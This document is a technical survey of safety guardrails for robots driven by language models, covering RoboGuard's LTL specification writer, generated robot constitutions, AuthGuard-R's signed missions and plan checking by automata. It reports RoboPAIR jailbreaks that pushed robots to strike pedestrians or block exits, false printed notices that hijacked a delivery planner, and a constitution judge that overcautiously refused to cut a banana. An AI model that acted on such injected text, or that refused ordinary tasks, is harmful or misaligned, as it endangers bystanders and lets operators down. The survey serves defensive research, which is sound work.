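# Plan checkers, motion filters and robust training as defences for robots controlled by language models

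## Choosing the safety rules, and the harms they leave out

Some robots take their instructions through a language model, which turns a request into a list of actions, or through a related model that turns camera images and a request directly into motor commands. These models make mistakes, and attackers can trick them, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the controlling model that can block, change or replace what the model proposes before the robot acts. Designers have to choose the rules it checks against, usually before the robot has seen the building it will work in. Some write a few broad principles and let a language model work out on the spot what they require. Others generate a long rulebook from examples of accidents, or list what the robot may do and forbid everything else.

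### A few broad principles

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail that starts from three short rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The rules don't name any rooms or objects, so a second language model, the specification writer, applies them to each scene without receiving any text from the user. It reads the rules together with the world model, the robot's stored record of places, objects and people, and writes constraints for that scene in a formal language. If it mistranslates a rule, the constraints will not enforce what the rule intended.

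In one published run, the scene contained three people, a knife, a hammer, a drill and a doorway. From the rule against harming anyone, the specification writer derived a ban on entering the two areas where people stood, a ban on inspecting any of the tools, and a requirement to leave the doorway after entering it. The appeal of a broad rule is that it covered the doorway without anyone having to foresee it. But the same rule also stopped the robot from inspecting the hammer, which a maintenance worker might reasonably ask it to find, even though the prompt had told the specification writer not to be too conservative.

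Different jobs need different rules, and Ravichandran and colleagues tested two further sets in simulation. A disaster-response robot had the rules "do not obstruct first responders" and "avoid hazardous areas"; they dropped the privacy rule because the robot's purpose is to find victims. A construction-site robot, which has to enter hazardous places, had "respect privacy" and "do not harm others". They attacked both with RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. They requested only harms that each robot's rules covered: blocking an exit or entering a keep-out zone in the disaster case, and covert surveillance or running into someone on the construction site. Under the disaster rules, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.5% with it, and the robot still handled every safe request, such as checking whether responders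 had a clear path. Only one unsafe behaviour got through across both rule sets.

This suggests that a designer can swap the rules without rebuilding the guardrail. It doesn't show how the guardrail handles harms the rules don't cover. The disaster robot had no rule against driving into a person, and the team did not test whether RoboGuard would stop it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physically acting AI, gives a reason to expect such gaps. It argues that general "common sense" safety is not enough for specialised work, which needs rules drawn from the domain.

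### Rules generated from data

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to get that coverage by having models write most of the rules. They use the word "constitution" for a set of plain-language rules placed at the start of a model's prompt.

The process starts with video frames of everyday tasks, recorded by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A vision-language model proposes an edit that would make the scene dangerous, and an image generator carries it out. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the edited image, along with instructions that would turn out well or badly in each context and rules to prevent the bad outcomes. One edit put a chainsaw on a table and led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because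 an instruction to pick up the chainsaw suits a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dinner table.

Thousands of rules made this way overlap and sometimes clash. To merge them, a model goes down the list and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. To amend a rule, a model invents a situation in which the rule gives the wrong answer, writes an amendment for it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which on a strict reading rules out life-saving surgery. Amending softened the law to an instruction to minimise harm.

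To compare constitutions the team built the ASIMOV benchmark. Its evaluation part has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and its scenarios come from the edited pictures, from US emergency-department records of real injuries, and from ethical dilemmas, some of them out of science fiction. The score, which Sermanet and colleagues call alignment, is the share of instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human one, so guessing earns about 50%. They ran each constitution twice. In the normal run the model simply applies it. In the adversary run the prompt also tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, which imitates a compromised model. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro include these:

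| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended ten times | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
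| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% in the last row averages the two runs, and most of the gain over having no rules comes from the adversary run. With a model that behaves normally, 128 much-amended rules raise agreement with people by only about four points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" reaches 86.3% in the same condition, and Sermanet and colleagues suspect that such scores reflect the underlying model more than the rules. The comparison with no rules is also uneven, because a model without a constitution has to judge whether something is desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks the rules. The constitution in the last row is also the best of 339, so some of its lead over the runners-up is probably luck.

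Amending the generated rules improved them a good deal, but amending Asimov's laws made them worse at every stage the team reported. The paper does not settle why, but its discussion of specific rules suggests a reason. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing to a well-behaved model and to one with inverted values, whereas "minimise harm" requires a judgement about what counts as harm. If that is right, each amendment that softens a short, absolute law gives a corrupted model more room for interpretation, while the amendments to the long constitutions added enough concrete detail to outweigh this. However, a constitution of 300,000 characters is slow to run and too long for a safety officer to read with care. Sermanet and colleagues point to a 32-rule version of about 12,500 characters that still averages 82.3%.

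It is important to read generated rules before using them, because some are odd. One required the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. That would severely limit a household robot, though a clinic might want a similar rule. Sermanet and colleagues therefore treat generated constitutions as drafts for people to edit, and they do not offer theirs for deployments that require safety guarantees.

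These scores come from Gemini 1.5 Pro and, on the injury questions, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Both models are long superseded, so the scores are better evidence of how rule sets compare than of how a current model would perform. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video to the text and images, draws again on hospital injury reports, and tests whether a model respects operating limits such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to the emphasis on rule following, arguing that a model can give the right yes-or-no verdict on a rule without understanding what makes a scene dangerous. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks built on a single moment and 540 that follow a situation over time.

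### Harms that a written rule misses

Principles and constitutions both describe what the robot must not do. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) instead has the designer list the actions, objects and places that one task needs, and its guardrail denies everything else. The designer doesn't have to imagine every harm, but must know everything the task requires, and the list does not address harm done with permitted things.

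Objects with a second use are the clearest example. Ravichandran and colleagues traced RoboGuard's failures to constraints missing from the specification writer's output, and one cause was that the writer had to recognise a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. In the run described above it did recognise this, and banned the robot from even inspecting the hammer. Either result can be wrong, depending on what the person wants the hammer for, which the world model does not record. RoboGuard's designers deliberately keep the user's words from the specification writer because they may carry an attack, so the writer lacks evidence about the person's purpose. This restriction seems reasonable for a patrol robot but poorly suited to a workshop assistant.

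Steps that are each permitted can also add up to harm, as Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks and failures in physically acting AI. Driving to a doorway and waiting are each harmless, but a robot that drives to a fire exit and waits there blocks it. RoboGuard handles this case because its doorway constraint covers the order of events and requires a robot that enters to leave later. The constraint sets no deadline, however, so a robot that leaves after twenty minutes still complies. It also exists only because the specification writer's instructions explain how to treat blocking and obstructing, and those instructions don't cover other combinations.

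Chepuri and Srivastava prove that when their authorisation check and a separate safety check both accept every step, the whole executed sequence is authorised and safe. But they define a safe sequence as one in which each step is safe in the state where it happens. The theorem therefore does not cover a harm that arises only from the combination of steps, unless the description of the state includes enough history to mark the last step as dangerous.

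Some hazards appear only after the robot has started. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' experiments with a physical robot, an attacker told it to find a person and run into them. The world model was empty at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraints and allowed the robot to explore. When the robot's mapping system added a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint against going there and stopped the plan. Broad rules worked here because the guardrail reapplied them whenever the world model changed. A rule written in terms of known rooms and objects would not have covered the person. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in a slightly different one, so a single check before the robot sets off is not enough.

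### Safe actions that nobody authorised

The remaining gap concerns actions that hurt no one. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot that an operator sends to carry a medicine package to Nurse Station 101. On the way its camera reads a printed notice: Station 101 is closed, deliver to Station 103. The planner, the language model that turns the instruction into a list of actions, treats the notice as an update and drives safely to the wrong station. A rule about collisions or hazardous areas finds nothing to object to. The two researchers call this safety-compliant mission hijacking, and define it for a plan P, a mission M and a starting state s₀ as

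SCMH(P, M, s₀) = X(P, s₀) · SA(P) · (1 − AA(P, M)).

Each term is 1 or 0. X is 1 if the robot can execute the plan, SA is 1 if the safety check accepts every step, and AA is 1 if every step is authorised for the mission. The product is 1 only when the robot can execute the plan and the safety check accepts every step, but at least one step is outside what the operator approved.

The AuthGuard-R defence starts before the robot moves. A program converts the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot's identity, the allowed actions, objects and regions, and numerical limits such as speed. The mission also includes conditions on the robot's state, an expiry time, a one-time number that prevents reuse, and the approval level for risky steps. A language model may suggest the entries, but they take effect only after they pass a fixed format check and the operator confirms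 them. The operator then signs the mission with a cryptographic key, so any later change invalidates the signature. If the request is ambiguous ("bring the package to the office"), the program must ask which package and which office before the operator signs.

During the task, AuthGuard-R translates each action the planner proposes into a standard form that lists the type of action, object, source, destination, numerical settings and tool, with a label recording where each piece of information came from. It then checks the signature and expiry time, that the mission is still active and belongs to this robot, and that the mission allows the action in the current state. The robot executes the action only if it passes all these tests and a separate safety check. The labels prevent the notice on the wall from redirecting the robot, because text from a camera can inform the planner's view of the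 corridor, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

Chepuri and Srivastava first built eleven unauthorised actions by hand, each chosen to pass the safety check. The safety check alone let all eleven through. Adding AuthGuard-R blocked all of them and still allowed all seven legitimate test actions. For the live trials, they planted false updates for two real planners in untrusted channels such as camera text, audio transcripts and printed notes. They tested each planner ten times on each of six kinds of deviation, first with fixed wording and then with a second model that revised the false update after reading the planner's last answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated from its mission in 11 of 60 trials with fixed wording and 12 of 60 with revised wording. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, deviated in 50 and 36 of 60 respectively. In total, the planners deviated in 109 of 240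 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions.

The first of those totals is more informative than the second because it shows that a planner's resistance varies enormously with the model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the more resistant of the two, accepted a swapped object in all ten fixed-wording trials. The 109 rejections mostly confirm that the program works as designed. If the signed mission names Station 101 and the proposal names Station 103, a comparison of the two fields has to fail, however persuasive the attacker's wording is. The attacker in these trials also targeted the planner and did not look for weaknesses in the check, such as a mistake in the translation to standard form.

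An early scenario accidentally exposed a weakness. The planner proposed a return to base, and AuthGuard-R accepted it because the mission did not require the battery to be low. After the researchers added that condition, the check rejected the same action. Signing a mission does not correct its writer's omissions. Chepuri and Srivastava call their evaluation preliminary and say it does not replace the larger tests they plan in a simulator, on robot software and against other defences. The trials so far used symbolic actions with no robot attached, and seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the check would obstruct ordinary work.

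### When no rule applies

No set of rules covers every situation, so the guardrail needs a fallback. It can refuse any action that isn't on its list of permitted actions, ask a person, or ask another language model to judge. Only the language model can object to a permitted action that has become dangerous, because the other two fallbacks are used only when an action doesn't match the list.

The evidence for judges is encouraging but thin. Sermanet and colleagues took seven self-driving situations in which RoboPAIR had already got the controlling model to issue a harmful command, such as hitting a pedestrian, and gave each command with its camera images to a separate model. Without a constitution or special prompting, this judge caught five of the seven. It caught all seven when the prompt also told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. It also caught all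 seven with some of the constitutions, in one case without either of those prompt additions. But all seven commands were harmful, so a judge that labelled every command harmful would have got the same score.

Without rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 83.6% of instructions, so it disagreed on about one in six, and in the adversary run its agreement fell well below chance. In live demonstrations, a judge with a constitution refused to let a user cut a banana because bananas are fragile, and objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count only the banana as a failure, since people disagree about the egg. A judge also cannot detect a danger that its inputs conceal. The same team left out RoboPAIR's text-only cases, arguing that no constitution can help a robot whose inputs indicate that it is delivering a cake when the package holds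 a bomb.

Refusing by default catches harms that nobody anticipated. AuthGuard-R rejects an ordinary action when a field is missing, when its information about the robot's state is out of date, or when the checking program itself fails. But an attacker may only want to stop the robot from working, and repeated false warnings can do that. Stopping is also not always safe, for example when a robot is holding something heavy or standing in an escape route. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a short list of emergency actions that the robot may still take under narrow conditions, such as releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. This list is also written in advance, so it may leave something out.

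Asking a person suits the notice on the wall, because the notice might be true. If the robot only refuses, the medicine goes undelivered, whereas an operator can ring the ward and sign a new mission for Station 103. AuthGuard-R requires more approval for riskier actions: one approval for driving along a public corridor, approval from both an operator and a supervisor for entering a restricted area, and a set number of approvers for something like disabling a safety interlock. Each approval covers one action under one version of the mission, so permission to enter one room does not extend to others.

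People are slow, though, and they can confirm the wrong destination or deliberately sign a harmful mission, which no signature scheme detects. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for supervisors to take longer than any computation, and suggest a small user study to measure the delay, which they have not yet run. An attacker who can trigger one question can presumably trigger many, until the operator approves them without reading. The planner in RoboGuard's experiments can request clarification when an instruction is too vague to plan from, but a planner under an attacker's control may never do so, so the question has to come from the guardrail.

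## Turning written rules into formal specifications

A program can check a robot's plan against a written rule such as "do not block the exit" only after the rule is rewritten as a specification, which states it in a formal language. RoboGuard, a safety guardrail, uses a language model to rewrite rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which suits rules about the order of events. The rest of the guardrail enforces whatever formula the model produces, even if that formula misstates the original rule.

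An LTL formula describes a trace, which is a sequence of steps. Its smallest parts are propositions, which are true or false at each step. In a robot's plan they usually stand for actions, so goto(exit) is true at the step in which the robot drives to the exit. These operators combine them:

| Formula | Read as | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not | φ is false at that step |
| φ ∧ ψ | and | φ and ψ are both true |
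| φ → ψ | implies | ψ is true, or φ is false |
| X φ | next | φ is true at the following step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |

The formula G ¬goto(basement) bans trips to the basement, and ¬goto(ward) U goto(wash_station) keeps the robot from setting off for the ward until it has gone to the washing station.

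### How RoboGuard's specification writer works

Before deployment, the designer gives the specification writer the safety rules and a description of the robot. The description lists each skill as a function signature with a name, arguments and a line on what it does. The robot in Ravichandran and colleagues' experiments had six functions, for driving to a region, mapping a region, inspecting an object, revising the plan, answering the user and asking for clarification. During operation, the writer also receives the current world model, a graph written as structured text. Its nodes are objects, including people, and regions the robot can drive to. Its links record which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object.

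The robot's skills and map determine which propositions a specification can use. Every proposition pairs an action with a place or object, so a robot that can only drive, in a building with two known regions, has exactly two propositions, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). The writer can therefore restrict only actions the robot can perform, and only in relation to places or objects on its map.

The writer does not receive the user's instruction, so an attacker who has taken over the planner cannot persuade the writer to drop a rule. The attacker has to find a harmful plan that the constraints miss, or falsify the map.

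The writer takes the rules in turn and returns one or more constraints for each, with a short explanation. A program then joins the results for all n rules into a single formula:

φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

A plan has to satisfy every part, so an extra constraint can make the guardrail stricter but never looser. The writer is also prompted to keep constraints separate where it can, for example G ¬a ∧ G ¬b instead of G(¬a ∧ ¬b). The two formulas mean the same thing, but separate constraints are easier to get right.

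To find out how much the reasoning matters, Ravichandran and colleagues removed it, so that the writer went straight from rules and map to formulas. They also raised the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, from 0 to 0.5. They then attacked each version with RoboPAIR in simulated office buildings and recorded the attack success rate:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
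|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Without reasoning | 12.8% | 25.7% |

Without reasoning, the model left out some constraints and got others wrong. Adding randomness in this setting doubled the attack success rate, which suggests that the model often gave a wrong formula about the same probability as the right one. With reasoning, the same randomness did not change the attack success rate.

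All four figures come from one model, GPT-4o, and count successful attacks rather than wrong formulas. In the published run with three people, a knife and a hammer, the writer produced eight constraints, and the attacker's plan broke only the ban on the area where two of the people stood, so mistakes in the other seven would not have affected the score. The published prompt asks for each constraint before its explanation. Language models generate text in order, so if GPT-4o followed that format, an explanation could only improve the constraints that came after it. The ablation does not test the opposite order, which would be easy to do.

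### Three attempts at the exit rule

An office robot's rule "do not block the exit" is easy to mistranslate as G ¬wait(exit), meaning that the robot never waits at the exit. RoboGuard's robot has no wait function, so wait(exit) would never be true and every plan would satisfy the formula. Even on a robot with a wait function, a plan consisting only of goto(exit) would satisfy the formula and leave the robot standing in the doorway.

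The formula G ¬goto(exit) does reject that plan, but it also rejects goto(exit) followed by goto(car_park), so the robot can't stop at the exit on its way out of the building.

Another attempt is G(goto(exit) → X ¬goto(exit)), which means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, its next step must be something else. This allows the trip to the car park, but whether it rules out the plan that ends at the exit depends on what "next" means at the final step. LTL originally describes endless traces, where a next step always exists, but a robot's plan stops. For finite traces, logicians distinguish a strong "next", which requires a further step in which φ holds, from a weak one, which holds automatically at the end. The plan that stops at the exit breaks the rule under the strong version, as it should, but passes under the weak one, leaving the robot blocking the door.

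*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), a paper on translating English into LTL for finite traces, gives an example of a formula whose meaning depends on whether the trace ends. On an endless trace, φ ∧ G(φ → (X ¬φ ∧ X X φ)) means that φ holds at every other step. On a finite trace with the strong "next", nothing can satisfy it, because each φ requires another φ two steps later, so the trace can never end.

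RoboGuard's prompt steers the writer away from "next" and towards G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)), which requires the robot to do something else at some step after goto(a). RoboGuard steps through a plan with a small state machine built from the formula, and accepts the plan if the machine finishes in an accepting state. A plan that ends with goto(exit) leaves the machine in a non-accepting state, so RoboGuard rejects it. The "next" formula would let this plan pass. On endless traces only two consecutive goto(exit) steps can break that formula, so the machine is still in an accepting state when the plan ends.

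Even RoboGuard's formula has a gap, because its propositions describe actions and not positions. Suppose a plan sends the robot to the exit and then calls the answer function to report its arrival. The second action is not goto(exit), so the plan satisfies both the "eventually" formula and the "next" formula, although the robot is still at the exit. The gap also affects other rules, such as those that ban regions. The goto function finds its own route, so a robot sent to the car park may drive through a banned region that does not appear in the plan. The inspect function drives the robot to wherever it can reach the object, which may also be inside a banned region. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the conversion from plan to formula as one-to-one, which suggests that it does not add these implied movements.

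A proposition such as at(exit), true whenever the robot is at the exit, would close much of this gap. The rule would become G(at(exit) → F ¬at(exit)). But the checker would then have to predict where each action takes the robot, and the rule would still set no deadline for leaving. A translation can easily lose that detail. In the run described above, the writer explained that a robot entering the doorway "must leave immediately", but the formula it attached only required the robot to leave eventually. In another run it attached the same formula to a road, and its explanation that the robot must leave "eventually" did match the formula.

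### Logical structure and names

Translating a rule requires finding its logical structure, such as "always", "not until" or "if this, then later that", and matching its words to the names of actions and objects in the robot's software, which researchers call grounding. A translator can get the structure right and still choose the wrong object. In one warehouse example, the instructions mention "the long chair" and "the glass for alcoholic beverage", but the names in the system are bench and wine_glass.

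The warehouse example comes from VLTL-Bench, introduced in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025). English, Walker and colleagues built the benchmark because earlier tests mostly scored only the structure of a formula. It covers a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. Each sentence comes with the correct formula, written once with placeholders and once with real names, and with two traces, one that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

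The same group then used the benchmark to test its own system. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, scored four systems twice, first on structure with placeholders and then on the full formula with names. The ranges cover the three settings:

| System | How it works | Structure correct | Structure and names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL | GPT-4.1 with templates | 41.8–43.6% | 26.2–38.4% |
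| NL2TL | a GPT model finds the phrases, a trained T5 model writes the formula | 95.0–99.0% | 46.2–60.1% |
| Lang2LTL | language model, then matching names by similarity of meaning | 100% | 38.8–73.6% |
| GinSign | small trained models, names chosen from a list | 100% | 93.4–98.3% |

NL2LTL and NL2TL have no naming step, so their results in the last column include one that the researchers added by prompting GPT models. The drop for Lang2LTL is the clearest evidence, because that system attempts the whole task. Its worst result, 38.8%, was in the warehouse, where people's words for things differ most from the system's names.

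GinSign gets its high scores by turning naming into a multiple-choice question. A small model first picks the action from a list, and the system then offers it only objects of the type that the action accepts. If an action takes one of 40 objects and one of 40 places, the model picks twice from a list of 40 instead of once from 1,600 combinations. Because the model only picks from lists, it cannot invent a name.

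RoboGuard's writer can invent a name, and may have done so in the run with the knife and the hammer. It banned construction_area_1 under the rule against harming people, because someone was standing there, and construction_1 under the rule about hazardous areas. Ravichandran and colleagues' description of the scene mentions only construction_area_1, so construction_1 may not have been on the map. A ban on a place that doesn't exist is valid LTL but has no effect. An invented name would have done no harm here, because the other ban already covered the area. A program could catch such slips by comparing every name in a formula with the map, but it would miss a real name used in the wrong place.

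GinSign's advantage shrinks in settings it was not trained on. When English and colleagues left one setting out of training and tested on it, the F1 score for choosing objects, which penalises both missed and wrong choices, fell to between 61% and 73%, although accuracy stayed at 94% or above. A robot guardrail faces this situation in every new building. English and colleagues also assume that the list of names stays fixed while the system runs, whereas RoboGuard's map grows as the robot explores.

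GPT-4o, the model behind RoboGuard's writer, was among the models tested on naming alone. Its F1 score for choosing objects was 95.1% in search and rescue, 87.0% for traffic lights and 70.3% in the warehouse. These figures bear only indirectly on RoboGuard. Its rules mention no objects, so its writer has to decide which things on the map count as hazardous, rather than what a phrase like "the long chair" refers to. None of these benchmarks tests that decision.

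### How newer models do

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their main benchmark covers structure alone, with 1,475 formulas. A program generated most of them at random, and rewriting some into equivalent forms supplied the rest. Fixed templates turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models then paraphrased it, giving 5,900 sentences in all. A translation counted as correct only if Spot, a standard LTL tool, found that it allowed exactly the same traces as the original. Bayat and colleagues also ran the models on the requirements from VLTL-Bench. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored:

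| Model | Random formulas | VLTL-Bench requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.98% | 76.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.75% | 73.81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.44% | 73.81% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.53% | 66.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.73% | 69.05% |

The right-hand column is surprising, because NL2TL's much smaller and older T5 model got at least 95% of structures right on the same benchmark. T5 probably did well because it had seen similar sentences in training. VLTL-Bench builds its thousands of sentences from only 43 logical patterns, a limitation its paper acknowledges, so a model that has learned those patterns can do very well without being able to handle a new one. The column also rests on few cases, and Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 there is a single formula.

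Scores fell again when the sentences described a robot's task. Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a two-wheeled vehicle could drive to, and had GPT-5.4-mini reword the results as instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of them correctly. Part of the drop comes from the model having to work out what the words refer to, but some probably comes from unrealistic instructions. One example in the rewording prompt tells a robot in the green region that it must always stay in the yellow region.

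The English sentences in the main benchmark had similar problems. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that all five models had failed to translate correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases in the set. The average score then rose by about ten points, so some apparent translation errors were caused by faults in the English. But this procedure could only raise scores, because nobody checked the sentences for which at least one model's translation had been marked correct.

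Complicated rules are harder to translate correctly. Bayat and colleagues measured complexity partly by the size of the state machine that a formula needs. In their statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half, with the other measures held constant. Larger formulas and more deeply nested time operators also lowered the odds, while the length of the English sentence made little difference. RoboGuard's constraints should therefore be easier to translate, since those in the published runs are as simple as G ¬goto(a) or G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)). Even so, Ravichandran and colleagues report that the writer missed some constraints about the order of events.

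The lowest scores come from technical requirements. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace, medical devices and robotics, and gave the translator a definition of every proposition. Its own trained system matched the reference formula in 27.8% of test cases. The best general-purpose model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, matched it in 15.4%, and GPT-4o in 14.7%. Both are now old models, and the study does not show how a current one would score.

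### Catching a wrong formula

The easiest remedy is to make sure the output is at least valid, using a program that blocks any next word that would break the grammar. In Quansah and Bonnah's system, this grammar-constrained output raised the share of well-formed formulas from 86.8% to 93.7%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 25.3% to 27.8%. Just describing the grammar in the prompt can make the results worse. When Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tried it in *LTLGUARD* on small models that can run on local machines, the share of Qwen2.5 14B's formulas with the right meaning fell from 68.5% to 34.2%.

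Quansah and Bonnah got a larger improvement by changing the language the model writes in. Their model writes in a restricted English, with phrases such as "always" and "in the next state", which a program converts exactly into LTL. When the model wrote LTL directly, only 16.7% of its formulas were correct.

A program can also reject formulas that no trace satisfies, which would make a guardrail block every plan, and formulas that every trace satisfies, which would make it block none. In Quansah and Bonnah's test, these checks and the grammar check together caught only 28.4% of the wrong formulas. The rest were well-formed but restricted behaviour in the wrong way. Only about a third of the formulas that passed all the checks were right.

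The two researchers read 100 of the undetected errors. In 41%, the formula grouped the logic wrongly, for example (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28% used the wrong time operator, often a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require the awaited event to happen. A further 26% had the wrong propositions or misread the context. Structure was therefore the larger problem when the translator had a definition of every proposition, whereas names were the larger problem in VLTL-Bench.

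Andresel and colleagues check whole sets of rules for contradictions. Two formulas may each be sensible but contradict each other, so that combining them blocks every plan. Their tool detects this and identifies the conflicting parts, which shows an engineer which rules to fix. This check could matter for RoboGuard whenever the map changes, because the writer then produces a new set of constraints that nobody has tested together.

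None of these checks compares the formula with what the rule's author meant. One way to get closer is to translate the rule several times and compare the results. Choosing the most common translation helps if the mistakes are random, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time. In RoboGuard's ablation with reasoning switched on, the attack success rate stayed at 4.3% when the randomness was increased, which suggests that the remaining errors were consistent. Sampling from different models is probably better, though they may make the same mistakes or disagree too often for a vote to be useful. Saha and colleagues gave the same texts to four generators. All four produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the sentences in a standard benchmark, but for only 25.0% of the sections from the Virginia driving code, which average 273 words each.

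NEUROSTAR, the system from Saha and colleagues, uses disagreements between candidate formulas to refine them. It turns the formulas into state machines, computes where they differ, and extracts example traces that one formula accepts and another rejects. A judging stage compares these traces with the original text to determine which behaviours each formula should add or remove. The generators then revise their formulas, and the cycle repeats until the formulas converge or it reaches a limit. Saha and colleagues report gains of 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best method on unambiguous benchmarks. On the driving code, the results for 89 of 106 sections met a necessary condition for correctness, which does not guarantee that they are correct.

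Comparing G ¬goto(exit) with RoboGuard's formula for the exit rule would produce the plan that goes through the exit to the car park. An office manager who has never seen LTL can tell whether the robot should be allowed to do that. Of all the remedies, this one probably requires the least effort from the people who know the building.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that runs a model on examples with known answers and uses its mistakes to set a confidence threshold, so that the error rate on new examples from the same source stays below a chosen level. English and colleagues describe ConformalNL2LTL, a system that applies this method to LTL by building the formula piece by piece. It requests human help when its confidence in a piece falls below the threshold, and otherwise keeps the piece. The guarantee is an average over many instructions, so it gives no assurance about any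 single safety rule. It also depends on the new instructions resembling the old ones, which is doubtful when a robot moves from an office to a building site.

Translating the formula back into plain language lets a person check it without knowing LTL. Bayat and colleagues use a program that does this with fixed phrases, so the English matches the formula exactly, and the user must approve it before their system builds a controller. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves the program's version. This is sensible because a model might hide the mistake that the user needs to see. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way, and list it as future work. A careful reader could easily approve "always, if the robot goes to the exit, then eventually it does not go to the exit" without noticing that it sets no deadline or that answering the user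 counts as not going to the exit.

Specialists also make mistakes. Saha and colleagues audited four widely used benchmarks and found that some reference formulas were wrong or trivial. One benchmark's formula for "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" lets the robot visit AP2 before AP1, but Saha and colleagues think the word "first" rules that out. Across two of the benchmarks, they removed 60 sentences, about 31%, because of this kind of ambiguity. Andresel and colleagues give another example, "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant might come in the same step, in the next one or at any later time. Only the person who wrote such a rule can settle which formula is right.

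In a guardrail like RoboGuard, no one can check each translation as it happens, because the model writes new constraints whenever the robot discovers something and the robot can't stop to have each one approved. A designer can instead fix the formula for each kind of rule in advance, test it on plans that should pass and plans that should fail, and let the model choose only the places and objects. RoboGuard's prompt already does a little of this with its formula for blocking. Quansah and Bonnah point out that fixed patterns cannot express a requirement that fits none of them.

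## Checking a plan before the robot acts

Once a safety rule exists as a formula, an ordinary program can test a robot's plan against it without asking a language model. The program converts the formula into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and reads the plan one step at a time. The state it reaches determines whether the plan passes. RoboGuard and the earlier Safety Chip both work this way. Other guardrails run short pieces of code, reason over a store of safety facts, or leave the whole check to a language model. Guardrails also differ in how they handle a rejected plan, which largely determines whether the robot can still finish its job.

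### Running a plan through an automaton

An automaton consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that takes the current state and the next step of the plan and returns the new state. For RoboGuard's exit rule, G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit)), the automaton needs only two states. In "pending", the robot has gone to the exit and still has to leave it. In "clear", the accepting state, it has no such obligation. The step goto(exit) always leads to "pending", and any other step leads to "clear".

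| Step | Action read | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | clear |
| 1 | goto(corridor) | clear |
| 2 | goto(exit) | pending |
| 3 | goto(yard) | clear |

This plan ends in "clear", so the checker accepts it. The shorter plan goto(corridor), goto(exit) ends in "pending", so the checker rejects it.

For a ban such as G ¬goto(basement), the automaton stays in an accepting state until it reads goto(basement), then enters a non-accepting state it can never leave. No later step can repair the plan, so a checker can reject it immediately. A robot at the exit can still leave, so a plan breaks the exit rule only by ending before the robot does so.

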